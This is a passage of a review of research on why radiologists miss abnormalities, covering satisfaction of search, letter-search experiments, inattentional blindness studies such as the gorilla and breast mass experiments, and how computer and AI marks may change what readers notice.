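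Franken, Berbaum and colleagues studied this loss in *Satisfaction of Search in the Detection of Plain-Film Abnormalities* (1994). According to Adamo and colleagues, Franken's group speculated that the bright areas drew readers' attention and that readers left duller areas with abnormalities unexplored. Adamo and colleagues describe the contrast as a dye injected into a vein, but the missed abnormalities lay outside the intestine, which suggests that in many of these examinations the contrast was inside it.

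The group then tested its guess with an eye tracker. *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1996) studied the gaze of ten radiologists, using the patients whose contrast films had produced the largest drops in detection in an earlier experiment. The radiologists spent significantly less time looking at the contrast-free areas of the contrast films than at the same areas of the plain films.

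The type of error also changed. On the plain films, readers had usually looked at the abnormalities they missed, but failed to recognise them or decided against reporting them. On the contrast films, they missed abnormalities mainly because they had not scanned the right places. Berbaum and colleagues conclude that these misses occur because readers scan the areas without contrast less.

This is the strongest evidence from radiologists that one conspicuous thing in an image can keep their eyes away from another. The plain films make it convincing because they show how readers miss this kind of abnormality when there is no contrast to draw their eyes away. If the researchers had tracked gaze only on the contrast films, the search errors could have occurred because the abnormalities were in places where radiologists rarely look, even without contrast.

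Later reviews disagree about the result. Adamo and colleagues write that search errors do not seem to contribute much to missed second abnormalities in chest and abdominal images. That matches the results for plain abdominal films but is the opposite of what Berbaum's group found on contrast films. Wu and Wolfe are closer to the original finding. They say that readers made search errors in some kinds of abdominal examination and recognition errors in others.

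Berbaum and colleagues chose the patients with the largest losses in detection, which made the cause easier to detect but may also have favoured one cause over another. Suppose contrast reduces detection a lot when it draws the eyes away from an abnormality, and only a little when it interferes with recognition. Most of the cases with the largest losses would then be of the first kind, even if the second kind were more common in practice. The experiment shows that neglect of the rest of the abdomen happens and can lead to missed abnormalities, but not what share of all misses on contrast films it explains.

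One possible reason that contrast draws radiologists' eyes away, while a lung nodule does not, is that contrast studies take more work to read. A reader has to follow a barium-filled bowel along its whole length, whereas a nodule takes a few seconds to judge. Another is that a doctor who orders a contrast study usually has a question about the organ that the contrast fills, so the radiologist may treat the rest of the abdomen as secondary. The brightness of the contrast may also matter. Comparing contrast films with plain films can't separate these reasons, because the workload, the purpose of the examination and the brightness all change together.

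AI marks raise the same difficulty. Like contrast, a mark is conspicuous, can be there from the start, and shows the reader which part of the image someone considered important. Neither has to indicate an abnormality, since contrast can outline a healthy bowel and a mark can be false. The abdominal studies compared films with and without contrast, so they do not show that a reader must find a first lesion before neglecting the rest of the image.

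This makes it harder to use gaze to tell the found-lesion account from the reliance account. Readers looked less at the areas without contrast, even though no radiologist takes the absence of barium around the gallbladder as a sign that the gallbladder is healthy. More search errors in unmarked tissue in an AI study therefore wouldn't show on their own that readers were relying on the software, because the marks may have drawn their eyes elsewhere.

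A single box around a nodule, though, is much smaller than a barium-filled bowel and quicker to check. In that respect it is more like the added nodule in the chest experiments, which did not stop readers from looking at the lesions they missed. An image with a dozen marks to check may be more like the contrast film.

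## Letter searches that tested why a second target is missed

Gaze recordings can show that a radiologist looked at an abnormality without reporting it, but not why finding one thing makes people miss another. To test possible causes, experimenters need many searches and images in which they can change one feature at a time. Few radiologists have time for this, so psychologists had untrained volunteers search for letters instead.

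### One or two Ts among Ls

In the standard task, the searcher looks for Ts among small, randomly placed and rotated shapes, each made of two bars at right angles. In a T, one bar meets the other at its midpoint. The other shapes look like badly drawn Ls because their bars meet off-centre. A display may contain one or two Ts, and in many versions some displays have none. Some Ts are dark grey and easy to spot, while others are as pale as most of the Ls. The searcher clicks on each T and then ends the trial.

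Researchers compare how often people find a pale T when it is the only target and when a dark T is also present. The dark T corresponds to the added nodule in the chest experiments, and the pale T to the native abnormality.

In *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) were the first to demonstrate the effect outside radiology, using ten experiments with untrained searchers. The volunteers knew no anatomy and had no diagnosis to complete, so the effect can't depend on medical training. The researchers concluded that it comes from a general habit of searching. They expected to find it at airports too, where a screener who spots a water bottle might overlook a box cutter.

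The effect varied with how often each kind of target appeared, how many targets people expected, and the pressure of time and rewards. Fleck and colleagues concluded that the effect arises when searchers think a particular target is unlikely and need to be efficient. Both conditions are common in radiology, but radiologists may miss second lesions for different reasons than the students who missed Ts in these experiments.

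Researchers have proposed that people miss a second target because they stop searching early, because they become ready for more targets like the first, or because the first target uses up attention or memory. Each explanation would give the found-lesion account of AI marks a different mechanism, and each predicts different misses.

### Do searchers stop early?

Fleck and colleagues found that people spent about as long on displays with two targets as on displays with one. As with the 1991 chest X-rays, similar total times don't rule out a shortened search. Cain and colleagues tested this more directly in 2013 by tracking searchers' eyes. According to Adamo and colleagues, people rarely quit immediately after finding the first T, and immediate quitting explained only a small share of the second Ts they missed. They had never looked at about half of the missed Ts, and had looked at the rest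 without reporting them.

Radiologists reading chest X-rays had looked at most of the abnormalities they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest two reasons why letter searches differ. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur, whereas a T can be anywhere. A T is also easy to recognise, so people are less likely to miss one after looking at it.

Early stopping could still matter even though few searchers quit immediately after finding a T. At four eye movements a second, a searcher who stops two seconds sooner looks at about eight fewer places, which is a lot in a display of 24 shapes. However, the half-and-half split covers all the misses, not just the extra ones caused by finding another T. Some of the Ts that nobody looked at would have gone unseen even if they had been the only target.

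Adamo, Cain and Mitroff later found that people who searched for less time after a first find were more likely to miss the second target, even after allowing for differences in vigilance. But people who search longer find more of everything. In the forest experiment by Hollingworth and colleagues, the time volunteers kept searching after finding a visible face correlated strongly (0.54) with how many faint faces they found in two-face scenes, and much less with how much the visible face reduced their detection of faint ones.

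Expectation offers a better test because experimenters can control it. Stothart and Brockmole sometimes asked searchers who had just found a target whether they expected another. Those who tended to say yes also searched longer, but this is only a correlation. In *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis*, Hollingworth and Niu showed two-target images more often to some groups than to others. As they had predicted, the satisfaction of search effect was larger when two-target images were rare.

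The experimenters set how often a second target appeared, so its rarity must have caused the additional misses. Hollingworth and Niu had expected rarity to make people stop searching early. But people who think a second target is unlikely might also want stronger evidence before clicking on a doubtful shape. Berbaum's group found this stricter threshold in radiologists. Under either explanation, an experiment in which half the images have two lesions may underestimate the effect in a clinic where few images do.

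If an AI mark makes a reader stop searching early, it should do so only when the reader accepts the mark as a real lesion. The extra misses should mostly be search errors, and they should be more common where second lesions are rare. The timing of the display should also matter. With a concurrent mark, almost the whole search happens after the first lesion is found. A second-reader display should not cause early stopping, because the reader has already finished searching.

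### Readiness for similar targets

Berbaum's group suggested in the early 1990s that finding one abnormality makes a reader more prepared to see similar ones, and so more likely to miss different ones. Psychologists call this a perceptual set. Fleck and colleagues showed that it can't be the whole explanation, because people also missed the second target when both targets were pale Ts.

Biggs and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated baggage search with close to 100 possible targets. The two targets in a bag could be identical, such as two pistols, share a colour, or belong to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. Searchers missed more second targets when the two were dissimilar, and the misses fell most when they were identical. But Adamo and colleagues report that some of the effect remained however similar the targets were. The category result may not be purely perceptual,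 because someone who finds a gun has a good reason to check for bullets.

Suppose AI software has boxed a nodule on a chest X-ray that also has an unmarked nodule and an unmarked broken rib. A reader with a perceptual set for nodules should be more likely to miss the broken rib than the second nodule. Even a false mark could have this effect, because readers have to think about what a nodule looks like to reject the mark.

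Relying on nodule-detection software should lead readers to make the opposite mistake, neglecting unmarked nodules but not ribs, because the absence of a box is evidence only about nodules. In practice, some readers may trust the software about things it can't detect. Still, recording which kinds of unmarked lesion readers miss could help separate the two accounts without an eye tracker.

### Attention and memory taken up by the found target

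The third explanation is that a found target uses up resources the searcher needs to find the next one. One of these resources may be working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second Ts when the first T vanished as soon as it was found than when it stayed on the screen. They inferred that a found T continues to occupy working memory if it remains visible.

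In another experiment, Cain, Biggs and colleagues ended the search when the searcher found one T, then showed the same display a few trials later with that T removed. People then found the remaining T as often as when the display had only one T from the start.

These results have other possible explanations. Removing a dark T also removes something that keeps attracting the eyes. When the display comes back later, the searcher hasn't found anything in it yet, so the usual temptation to stop early is gone. Splitting the search in two should therefore help even if memory has nothing to do with the misses.

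Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, tested memory more directly. In three experiments, people searched while also doing a memory task with colours or shapes. This extra load should have increased second misses if a shortage of working memory causes them, but it had no effect.

Searching for two targets made people worse at the memory task, rather than the reverse, when both tasks depended on the same feature. So found targets may well take up memory without that causing people to miss the second target. Perhaps people prioritized the search over the memory task.

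The evidence for the attention explanation is stronger. When items flash up one after another in the same place, people often miss a target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after one they have detected. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Self-Induced Attentional Blink*, found a similar lapse in the letter search, where people set the sequence themselves by moving their eyes. They were more likely to miss the second T if they looked at it 200 to 500 milliseconds after looking at the first, which is roughly one or two eye movements later.

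Other experiments fit this pattern. People with longer attentional blinks on a separate test missed more second targets. Crowding a T with other shapes made it harder to find after the searcher had found another T, but not when it was the only T.

Still, the lapse explains only some of the misses in letter searches, and probably few in radiology. A reader who spends most of a minute on a chest X-ray has many chances to return to a lesion after half a second of poor attention. So short a lapse also cannot explain the misses in Berbaum's 1998 experiment, where readers looked at the missed abnormalities for several seconds.

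Judging a false AI mark may take as much attention as judging a true one, or more if the false mark is hard to dismiss. False marks should therefore also cause misses if attention is the problem, but only marks that readers accept should do so if the problem is early stopping. The brief lapse would mainly affect unmarked lesions that the reader looks at straight after the marked spot, perhaps because they are close to it. Working memory is a weaker reason to worry, since a box that stays on the screen saves the reader from remembering where the lesion is. If a found target does harm by remaining visible, hiding the marks once the reader has judged them might help, though the marked lesion would still be visible.

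### The attentional template theory

In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues tried to combine these findings in the attentional template theory. A template is a mental representation of what a person is looking for. They suggest that before a search, it can be stored in long-term memory, where it takes little mental effort to maintain. Finding a T brings that particular T into working memory as the new template.

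If the template for the found T stayed active, attention would favour similar shapes, as a perceptual set requires, and fewer resources would be left for recognising other targets. The template would fade with time, so people who kept searching would recover, which would explain why second targets are missed less often in longer searches.

Adamo and colleagues described the theory as "largely untested". Two of them, Adamo and Schmidt, have since reported four studies of it in *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors* (2024). Searchers looked for up to two targets, which could be Ts or Ls and could differ in rotation. They missed more second targets when the two were dissimilar. One study also recorded the P300, an electrical brain response that accompanies the recognition of a target. The P300 was smaller when the two targets were dissimilar. When people found only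 one target, the P300 was the same whether or not the display held a second, which suggests that their brains had not registered the missed target as a target.

Adamo and Schmidt conclude that the results broadly support the theory, but the similarity effect appeared at search durations of one second or less. An effect that brief might matter in a quick letter search but hardly at all in the much longer reading of a chest X-ray. The theory also has difficulty explaining why loading working memory did not increase misses in the experiments of Gorbunova and colleagues. It isn't needed to explain why longer searches help, since people who search longer also look at more of the display. The theory's distinctive prediction is that the disadvantage for dissimilar targets shrinks as the search goes on.

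The theory predicts that readers using AI marks are most likely to miss an unmarked lesion of a different kind just after judging a marked one. If they judge the marks first and then search the rest of the image for half a minute, most of the added risk should be gone. This prediction is much less worrying than the one early stopping makes for the same display.

### How the choice of calculation inflates the effect

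These explanations all concern what happens after a first find. Many psychologists therefore counted only the two-target trials in which people found the dark T first, or found only the dark T. They compared how often people in those trials went on to find the pale T with how often people found a pale T on its own. Becker and colleagues criticise this comparison because it leaves out the easy two-target cases, in which people found the pale T first, but keeps the easy cases among the one-target trials.

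In an invented example of 100 trials with two targets, people find target A in 60 trials and target B in 80. They find both in 45, and in 36 of these they find B before A. They therefore find only B in 35 trials, only A in 15 and neither in 5.

People find B first, or find only B, in 36 + 35 = 71 trials. They go on to find A in 36 of these, a rate of 0.507. The overall rate for A is 0.60, so finding B seems to have lowered the rate by about nine percentage points.

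If finding one target has no effect on finding the other, people should find both in 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of trials. They found B first in 36 of the 45 trials where they found both, or 80%, so they should find B and then A in 38.4% of trials. They should find B and miss A in 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%. The expected rate of finding A after finding B first is therefore 38.4 ÷ (38.4 + 32) = 0.545.

| Trials counted | A found | Expected if finds are independent | Difference |
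|---|---|---|---|
| B found first, or only B found | 36 of 71 (0.507) | 0.545 | 0.038 |
| B found, in any order | 45 of 80 (0.563) | 0.600 | 0.038 |

The counting method accounts for more than half of the apparent nine-point loss. The remaining loss of less than four points could be chance, since there were only 71 trials. Becker and colleagues therefore calculate the observed and expected rates for each person and test the difference across the group.

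The table's second row shows that the problem comes from selecting trials by the order in which people found the targets. Fleck and colleagues originally counted every trial in which people found the dark T, whichever target they found first. When Adamo and colleagues compared the methods on one set of data, this older count gave an effect almost the same size as Becker's.

The invented example uses the version of the test in Adamo and colleagues' review, which takes the rate for A from the two-target trials. Becker and colleagues take that rate from trials where A is the only target. If people find A in 65% of those trials, the expected rate rises to 0.598 and the loss grows from about four points to nine.

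The two-target version can understate the loss because the 60% already includes misses that B caused. It also leaves out any harm B does just by being present, so the one-target baseline seems better for AI marks.

Both versions assume that, without any effect, finding one target would not change the chance of finding the other. This may be wrong, because searchers may be more alert on some trials than on others, which would make them more likely to either find both targets or miss both. They would then find both more often than the calculation predicts, which could hide part of a real effect.

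The correction can shrink the effect or remove it. Becker and colleagues ran two experiments with 59 students in total, and the usual calculation gave a significant effect in both, but the corrected one gave none. They then reanalysed an experiment with pale and dark Ts by Adamo and other researchers, and the effect shrank from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations but remained significant. In the forest experiment, people who had found the visible face went on to find 46.2% of the faint ones, against a corrected expectation of 55.4%. For the 18 radiologists, the figures were 47.4% and 66.3%. The effect is therefore real in some searches, but published effect sizes based on the usual calculation are probably too large.

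Adamo's group had tried another remedy, comparing each two-target display with a copy in which another shape replaced one of the Ts. This reduced the effect only to 1.50. Becker and colleagues say the comparison falls short because the same layout is not equally hard every time someone searches it.

Some targets are reliably hard to find, though. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, showed 22 people every display twice. In displays with one high-contrast and one low-contrast T, people missed the same T both times in 12.8% of cases, almost twice the 6.8% expected by chance. Most of these were low-contrast Ts, so people miss a faint second target partly because it is faint.

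The effect is measured against accuracy on single-target displays, so it can also appear to change when only that baseline changes. *Great expectations* compared searchers whose instructions led them to expect few or many targets. The two groups found both targets about equally often (56% and 53% of two-target trials), but the measured effect differed between them, presumably because the instructions had changed how people searched the single-target displays.

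Most of the chest experiments avoid the bias because Berbaum's group scored the native abnormality whether or not readers had found the nodule. The result of the 1994 experiment on missed fractures is less secure. Becker and colleagues point out that the effect was significant only when the analysis was limited to the 85% of cases in which readers had reported the additional fracture.

Becker and colleagues worry that this restriction introduced the same bias. It didn't necessarily do so, because the restriction, like the second row of the table, ignores the order of the finds. But a result that appears only in part of the data is weaker evidence that one fracture makes readers miss another.

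### Masses and calcifications in virtual mammograms

Letter searches leave out the difficulty of telling a lesion from normal tissue. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) included this difficulty while keeping control over the targets in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*. They simulated breast anatomy on a computer and inserted up to two lesions, either masses or single calcifications (small deposits of calcium). The searchers were undergraduates, plus residents, fellows and radiologists with experience of breast imaging, and all of them knew there could be two lesions.

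Both groups found second lesions less often than single ones, so experience did not remove the effect. The size of the effect is uncertain because comparing second lesions with single lesions can introduce the bias that Becker and colleagues describe.

The undergraduates were more likely to miss a second lesion if it differed from the one they had found, such as a calcification after a mass. Similarity made little difference to whether the experienced searchers detected the second lesion, but both groups found similar second lesions faster than dissimilar ones.

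Finding a mass therefore seems to have primed even experienced searchers to find another mass, but they still found the calcification eventually, perhaps because they check for both kinds of lesion by habit. If an AI mark works the same way, a box around a mass would make an experienced reader slower to find an unmarked calcification but wouldn't necessarily make them miss it. The delay would matter more for a reader who is short of time or inclined to stop early, because they might end the search before reaching the calcification.

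## The gorilla and the breast mass: missing what one is not looking for

The volunteers in the letter searches and the readers of the virtual mammograms knew what kinds of target they might find. Radiologists can also miss an abnormality because they are looking for something else, even if they have not yet found anything.

### A gorilla among the nodules

The best-known demonstration is *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), by Drew, Võ and Wolfe. Its title refers to a 1999 experiment in which about half the viewers counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe the radiology version in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Twenty-four radiologists scrolled through five chest CT scans, looking for lung nodules. Drew's group had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average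 nodule, into the last scan. They then asked the radiologists three increasingly specific questions about what they had noticed. Twenty of the 24 (83%) had missed the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

In Berbaum's chest X-ray experiments, a reader who left a broken rib out of a report might have seen it and decided not to mention it. Drew's questions remove this ambiguity, because a radiologist who had seen the gorilla and thought it irrelevant had three chances to say so. Most of these misses therefore look like real failures to notice, although Drew's group did not specify which answers counted as noticing.

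Each person can take the test only once, because anyone who has just answered a question about a gorilla will look for gorillas in the next scan. The method therefore yields one yes or no per radiologist and cannot give a false-alarm rate or an ROC area.

Drew's group also tested 25 people without medical training, who found fewer nodules than the radiologists did and all missed the gorilla. The researchers took the difference (four of 24 radiologists noticed it, against none of the untrained group) as a sign that expertise gives some protection. Hults and colleagues think four noticers are too few to support that, and a quick calculation supports their view. If both groups were equally likely to notice the gorilla, all four noticers would be radiologists about one time in 20. The untrained group was also struggling with an unfamiliar task, and people are more likely to miss the unexpected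 when a task is harder.

### Why the gorilla says little about patients

Part of the skill of reading scans is ignoring shapes that cannot be disease, so missing the gorilla might be harmless or even a sign of competence. Robson and Tangen (2023) make this argument about fingerprint analysts in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. The analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print, which Robson and Tangen interpret as experts filtering out irrelevant information.

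Radiologists might also be expected to do better with real disease. In laboratory tests with moving shapes, people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles the ones they are following, and a tumour resembles a lung nodule more than a gorilla does. Radiologists also have strong professional and legal reasons to care about tumours.

### The breast mass

In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, including Drew, tested whether radiologists also miss real disease when they are not looking for it. They asked 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, to read a practice scan and then six chest CT scans, clicking on every lung nodule at least 3 millimetres across. The instructions did not mention any other abnormality. The last scan came from a patient with 11 nodules, a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, and lymphadenopathy (swollen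 lymph nodes). The mass was visible on 17 of the scan's 66 slices.

After the last scan, the radiologists answered yes-or-no questions, ending with whether the scan showed signs of breast cancer and of lymphadenopathy. Of the 50 radiologists, 33 answered no for breast cancer and 15 answered no for lymphadenopathy.

Those counts may be too low. Two of the 17 radiologists who said yes to breast cancer had just denied noticing any other medically relevant finding, so the question may have prompted their answer. If both had missed the mass, the miss rate would be 70% instead of 66%.

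The mass might simply have been hard to see, since the scans were shown at display settings suited to the lungs. The researchers had picked a case in which the mass seemed obvious at those settings, but they already knew it was there. So they showed the same scan, at similar settings, to 30 other radiologists and gave them a different task.

| | Nodule search | Wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50 | 30 others |
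| Scans | Six after a practice scan, with the mass in the last | Two, with the mass in either |
| Task | Click on every nodule | Tick the abnormalities present, from a list |
| Missed the breast mass | 33 (66%) | 1 (3%) |
| Missed the lymphadenopathy | 15 (30%) | 3 (10%) |

The mass was plainly visible to radiologists who were looking for it. Instructions changed the decision threshold in the 1999 experiment by Kundel and colleagues, but a threshold change is unlikely to explain this result, because a mass nine centimetres wide is not weak evidence. The lymph node result is less certain (p = 0.053).

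The miss rate for such masses was two thirds in the narrow search and 3% in the wider one, but the 3% can't be taken as the rate for broad searches in general. The list in the wider search included "a breast mass" and "lymphadenopathy" by name, which gave those readers two specific things to check for. (Hults and colleagues leave this second experiment out of their review because an abnormality on a list is no longer unexpected.) The readers also had less to do, since one nodule was enough to tick the box for nodules, whereas the first group had to find all 11.

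An ordinary reading request lies somewhere between the two tasks, and its miss rate probably does too. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients (35%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, a miss rate of about 8%. Nobody had told the routine readers to search for only one thing, so they apparently missed more lesions just because they didn't have that type in mind.

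Something similar seems to happen in lung cancer screening. According to *Deep learning model for automatic detection of incidental adrenal abnormalities*, radiologists reading the screening scans concentrate on the lungs and often neglect abnormalities in the adrenal glands, which the scans also cover.

### Why experience did not protect the readers

Radiologists who missed the breast mass had about as many years of experience as those who saw it, and were about as good at finding nodules. Chest specialists did no better than the others. Williams and colleagues calculated that the data on years of experience were about three times as likely if experience made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence at best. The data on how many chest scans a radiologist reads each week were inconclusive.

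Results are similar in other professions. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants. On average, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item. Given the margin of error, expertise could provide a useful benefit or be a slight disadvantage.

One reason may be that experience makes radiologists better at the search they are doing, which here was for nodules. Experienced readers have learned where nodules don't occur. The breast mass lay outside the chest wall, and Hults and colleagues suggest this is why radiologists missed it more often than the lymphadenopathy. The gaze data can't settle this. Readers who noticed the mass looked at it somewhat longer, but perhaps because they had noticed it.

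Experience may still help in ordinary practice in another way. Wu and Wolfe point out that radiologists train to find incidental findings (significant abnormalities that are not the reason for the scan) and may have search routines for them. The instruction to click on nodules gave the 50 radiologists no reason to use such routines. If this is right, experience should matter more when the task is to read the whole scan. We can't tell from the wider search, because almost everyone found the mass.

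### No first finding required

Radiologists can fail to report a visible lesion because of either satisfaction of search or inattentional blindness. Satisfaction of search requires another abnormality in the scan, but inattentional blindness can occur even when the lesion is the only abnormality, because the task determines what the reader is ready to see.

Berbaum's group added a nodule and left the task unchanged, whereas Williams and colleagues varied the task on the same scan.

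The scan contained 11 nodules, so satisfaction of search may also have contributed to the first group's misses. The nodules can't be the whole explanation, because the second group saw the same ones and nearly always reported the mass. But marking 11 nodules takes more attention than noticing that there are some, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that work from the effect of the instruction. Testing both sets of instructions on a scan with the breast mass but no nodules would separate the two effects.

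Changing the task cut misses of the breast mass by 63 percentage points, whereas adding a nodule to a chest X-ray lowered detection by only 6 or 7. Some of that gap is due to the list that named the mass, and some to the choice of lesion. Changing the task can make less difference for a subtle lesion that readers often miss anyway. Even so, a reader's understanding of the task could easily impair detection more than a first finding does.

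Some evidence suggests that the two effects also differ psychologically. Hults and colleagues report that people who do worse on vigilance tests are more likely to miss a second target. In a meta-analysis of 74 samples, by contrast, standard measures of cognitive ability barely predicted who would notice an unexpected object. This difference is only suggestive, because whether someone noticed the object is a single yes or no, and such crude measures tend to produce weak correlations.

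Some researchers draw a less firm line between satisfaction of search and inattentional blindness. Wu and Wolfe call them "possibly related", and Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, treats satisfaction of search as the clinical form of inattentional blindness. The two do overlap if finding one lesion makes a reader more ready to notice similar ones, because the find then narrows the search much as an instruction would. The distinction is still useful in practice, because searching for longer after a first find may help a reader who would otherwise have stopped early but won't do much for one who spends the extra time looking for more nodules.

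### Could software set the task?

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest CT with software that marks only lung nodules. The radiologist knows the rest of the scan matters, but has to decide at every mark whether the spot is a nodule. After a dozen of these decisions, the reading may have become a nodule search much like the one in the breast mass experiment.

This is an inference. No published experiment appears to have tested it directly by comparing how often radiologists miss an unrelated abnormality with such software on and off. The nearest recent work, such as the mammography study covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, concerns lesions that the software is supposed to find, so reliance on the software could explain the results.

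A direct test could distinguish this effect from both accounts introduced earlier. Readers would examine a scan with a breast mass and no nodules, with nodule software either off or on but marking nothing. The found-lesion account predicts no extra misses of the breast mass. The reliance account also predicts none, provided the readers know that the software checks only for nodules. If they still missed the mass more often with the software on, it would probably be because the software had changed what they thought their task was.

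The closest laboratory parallel is Nicoll's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, in which players of a military video game clicked on any threat they saw. In some conditions, cues marked the common threats but never a rare one. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and the cues had no clear effect on how often players missed it. In the second, it appeared only once per player, and players with cues missed it more often.

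Looking for the rare threat was part of the task from the start, as looking for a breast mass is part of a radiologist's job, so cues can apparently narrow a search even when the instructions are broad. The first experiment suggests that cues may cause fewer misses once people have learned to expect the uncued target. If so, nodule software should most impair detection of abnormalities that radiologists rarely see on chest scans. In the second experiment, even uninformative cues increased misses. Clutter could explain this, but Nicoll did not find the same increase when he repeated the experiment in virtual reality.

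Surgeons can also miss what they are not looking for when they use augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to their view of the patient. In one of four experiments reviewed by Hults and colleagues, surgeons steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and a displaced optic nerve. Twelve of the 17 surgeons with an ordinary display noticed at least one of these, compared with one of the 15 who also saw outlines of the anatomy.

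The graphics may not cause the harm, though. In another of the experiments, nine of ten people working without guidance noticed a surgical clip, compared with four of ten when the guidance was on a separate screen, where it covered nothing, and two or four of ten when graphics were over the view. In a third, people watched a video of an operation, and the graphics made no real difference, but counting instrument movements did. Only 8% of those who counted noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those who just watched. If the same holds for AI marks, the number of marks a reader has to judge may matter more than how they look. In a non-medical experiment, Kim, Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Go with AR*, similarly found that people noticed fewer uncommon objects around them when the display held more virtual items.

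Evidence from radiologists is less worrying. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues describe, 37 radiologists read abdominal CT scans and reported anything of concern. Some had been told that the patients were potential liver donors, and the rest that they were potential kidney donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but did not detect significantly more abnormalities there than in the other organ. This task resembles reading with nodule software more than the breast mass experiment does, because the radiologists had a hint about where to concentrate and remained responsible for the whole scan. Nodule software may well have a similarly modest effect, far below the 63-point difference in the breast mass experiment. With so few readers, though, the donor experiment could easily have missed a real harm to detection.

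Software can also leave out what nobody asked it to find. In a University of Utah news release about the breast mass study, Drew says that AI would not necessarily solve the problem, because it is only as good as its training and programming. Shin gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each describing a nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. The models mentioned nearly every dangerous finding when told to report all significant findings, but only 8% to 53% of them, depending on the model, when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule. These models are no longer the newest, and the study included no radiologists. Still, a radiologist who asks such a model only about the nodule may get an answer that leaves out the same finding the radiologist has overlooked.

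## Computer marks that pointed only at the added nodule

In the added-nodule experiments, radiologists had to find the nodule themselves. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, used computer marks to point it out, hoping that this might reduce satisfaction of search. If searching for nodules leaves a radiologist with less attention for other abnormalities, a computer that does the searching should free some of that attention for findings such as broken ribs and hernias.

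The group simulated the computer prompts instead of using real software. The prompts appeared only when an X-ray had an added nodule, and they always pointed at it. Real systems also mark harmless tissue, so this was computer-aided detection at its best.

### A white dot on the response sheet

Sixteen readers each read 57 chest X-rays twice, once with the added nodule and once without. About half of the X-rays had a native abnormality. Each film came with a paper response sheet with a small copy of the image. If the film had the added nodule, a white dot marked it on the copy. Readers had to check that spot on the film and tick a box to accept or reject the dot. They then drew any other abnormalities on the copy and rated each from 1 (suspicious, but probably normal) to 4 (definitely abnormal).

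The dot was on paper, so the results can't be explained by it covering tissue on the film. The form also listed the nodule first, so a reader who worked through it in order dealt with the nodule before reporting anything else. In the original experiments, some readers found the native abnormality before the nodule, which diluted any effect of finding the nodule. If finding a nodule causes later misses, the prompts should therefore have made the effect larger.

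The prompts helped readers report more nodules, 49 compared with 43 in an earlier experiment without prompts (p < 0.01). If these are averages per reader, as they appear to be, a typical reader still left out about eight nodules marked with a dot, evidently because readers judged the dots instead of simply accepting them.

The readers still did worse on native abnormalities when the nodule was present. The ROC area fell from 0.68 without the nodule to 0.65 with the nodule and its dot. This drop was not detectably different from the one in the earlier experiment (p = 0.52). Berbaum and colleagues concluded that even prompts that are never wrong do not counteract satisfaction of search.

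### How little a p-value of 0.52 rules out

If the drop from 0.68 to 0.65 is real, the prompts didn't abolish the effect. The drop was significant at the usual 0.05 level on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a fall. A two-tailed test, which allows for a change in either direction, would double the p-value. Earlier experiments had found a fall, so the one-tailed test is defensible, but it makes this result look a little firmer than it is.

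It is much harder to tell whether the prompts made the effect larger or smaller. If the one-tailed p-value was only just under 0.05, the standard error of the drop with 16 readers would be about 0.017, and its 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to nearly 0.07. If the drop in the earlier experiment was equally uncertain, the two drops would have to differ by about 0.05 for the difference to be significant. If the prompts had halved a true loss of 0.06 or tripled a true loss of 0.01, the change could easily have gone unnoticed.

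The prompts raised the number of nodules reported by about 14%. If a nodule does harm only when the reader finds it, the loss should have grown by roughly the same proportion, say from 0.026 to 0.030. An experiment with 16 readers could not detect a change that small, whatever the exact p-value.

### The dot and the nodule always came together

The main problem is that the nodule and the dot always appeared together, and a larger sample would not have solved that.

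| What the reader saw | Earlier experiment | 2007 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No nodule, no dot | Yes | Yes |
| Nodule, no dot | Yes | No |
| Nodule with a dot | No | Yes |
| Dot on normal tissue | No | No |

The 2007 experiment only compared X-rays that had neither the added nodule nor the dot with X-rays that had both, so its two ROC areas fit two explanations equally well. The nodule might have caused the whole loss, as it had before, while the dot had no effect. Or the dot might have removed the nodule's usual effect by sparing readers the work of finding it, but done just as much harm by drawing their attention to one spot.

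Isolating the dot's effect would require the same readers to read X-rays with the nodule but no dot. Berbaum and colleagues had to take that condition from another experiment, so any other difference between the two experiments could also have affected the comparison. When they repeated the test without prompts in 2015, the nodule made no difference to accuracy. If they had compared the prompted readers with the 2015 readers instead, the dots would have seemed to cause the entire loss of accuracy.

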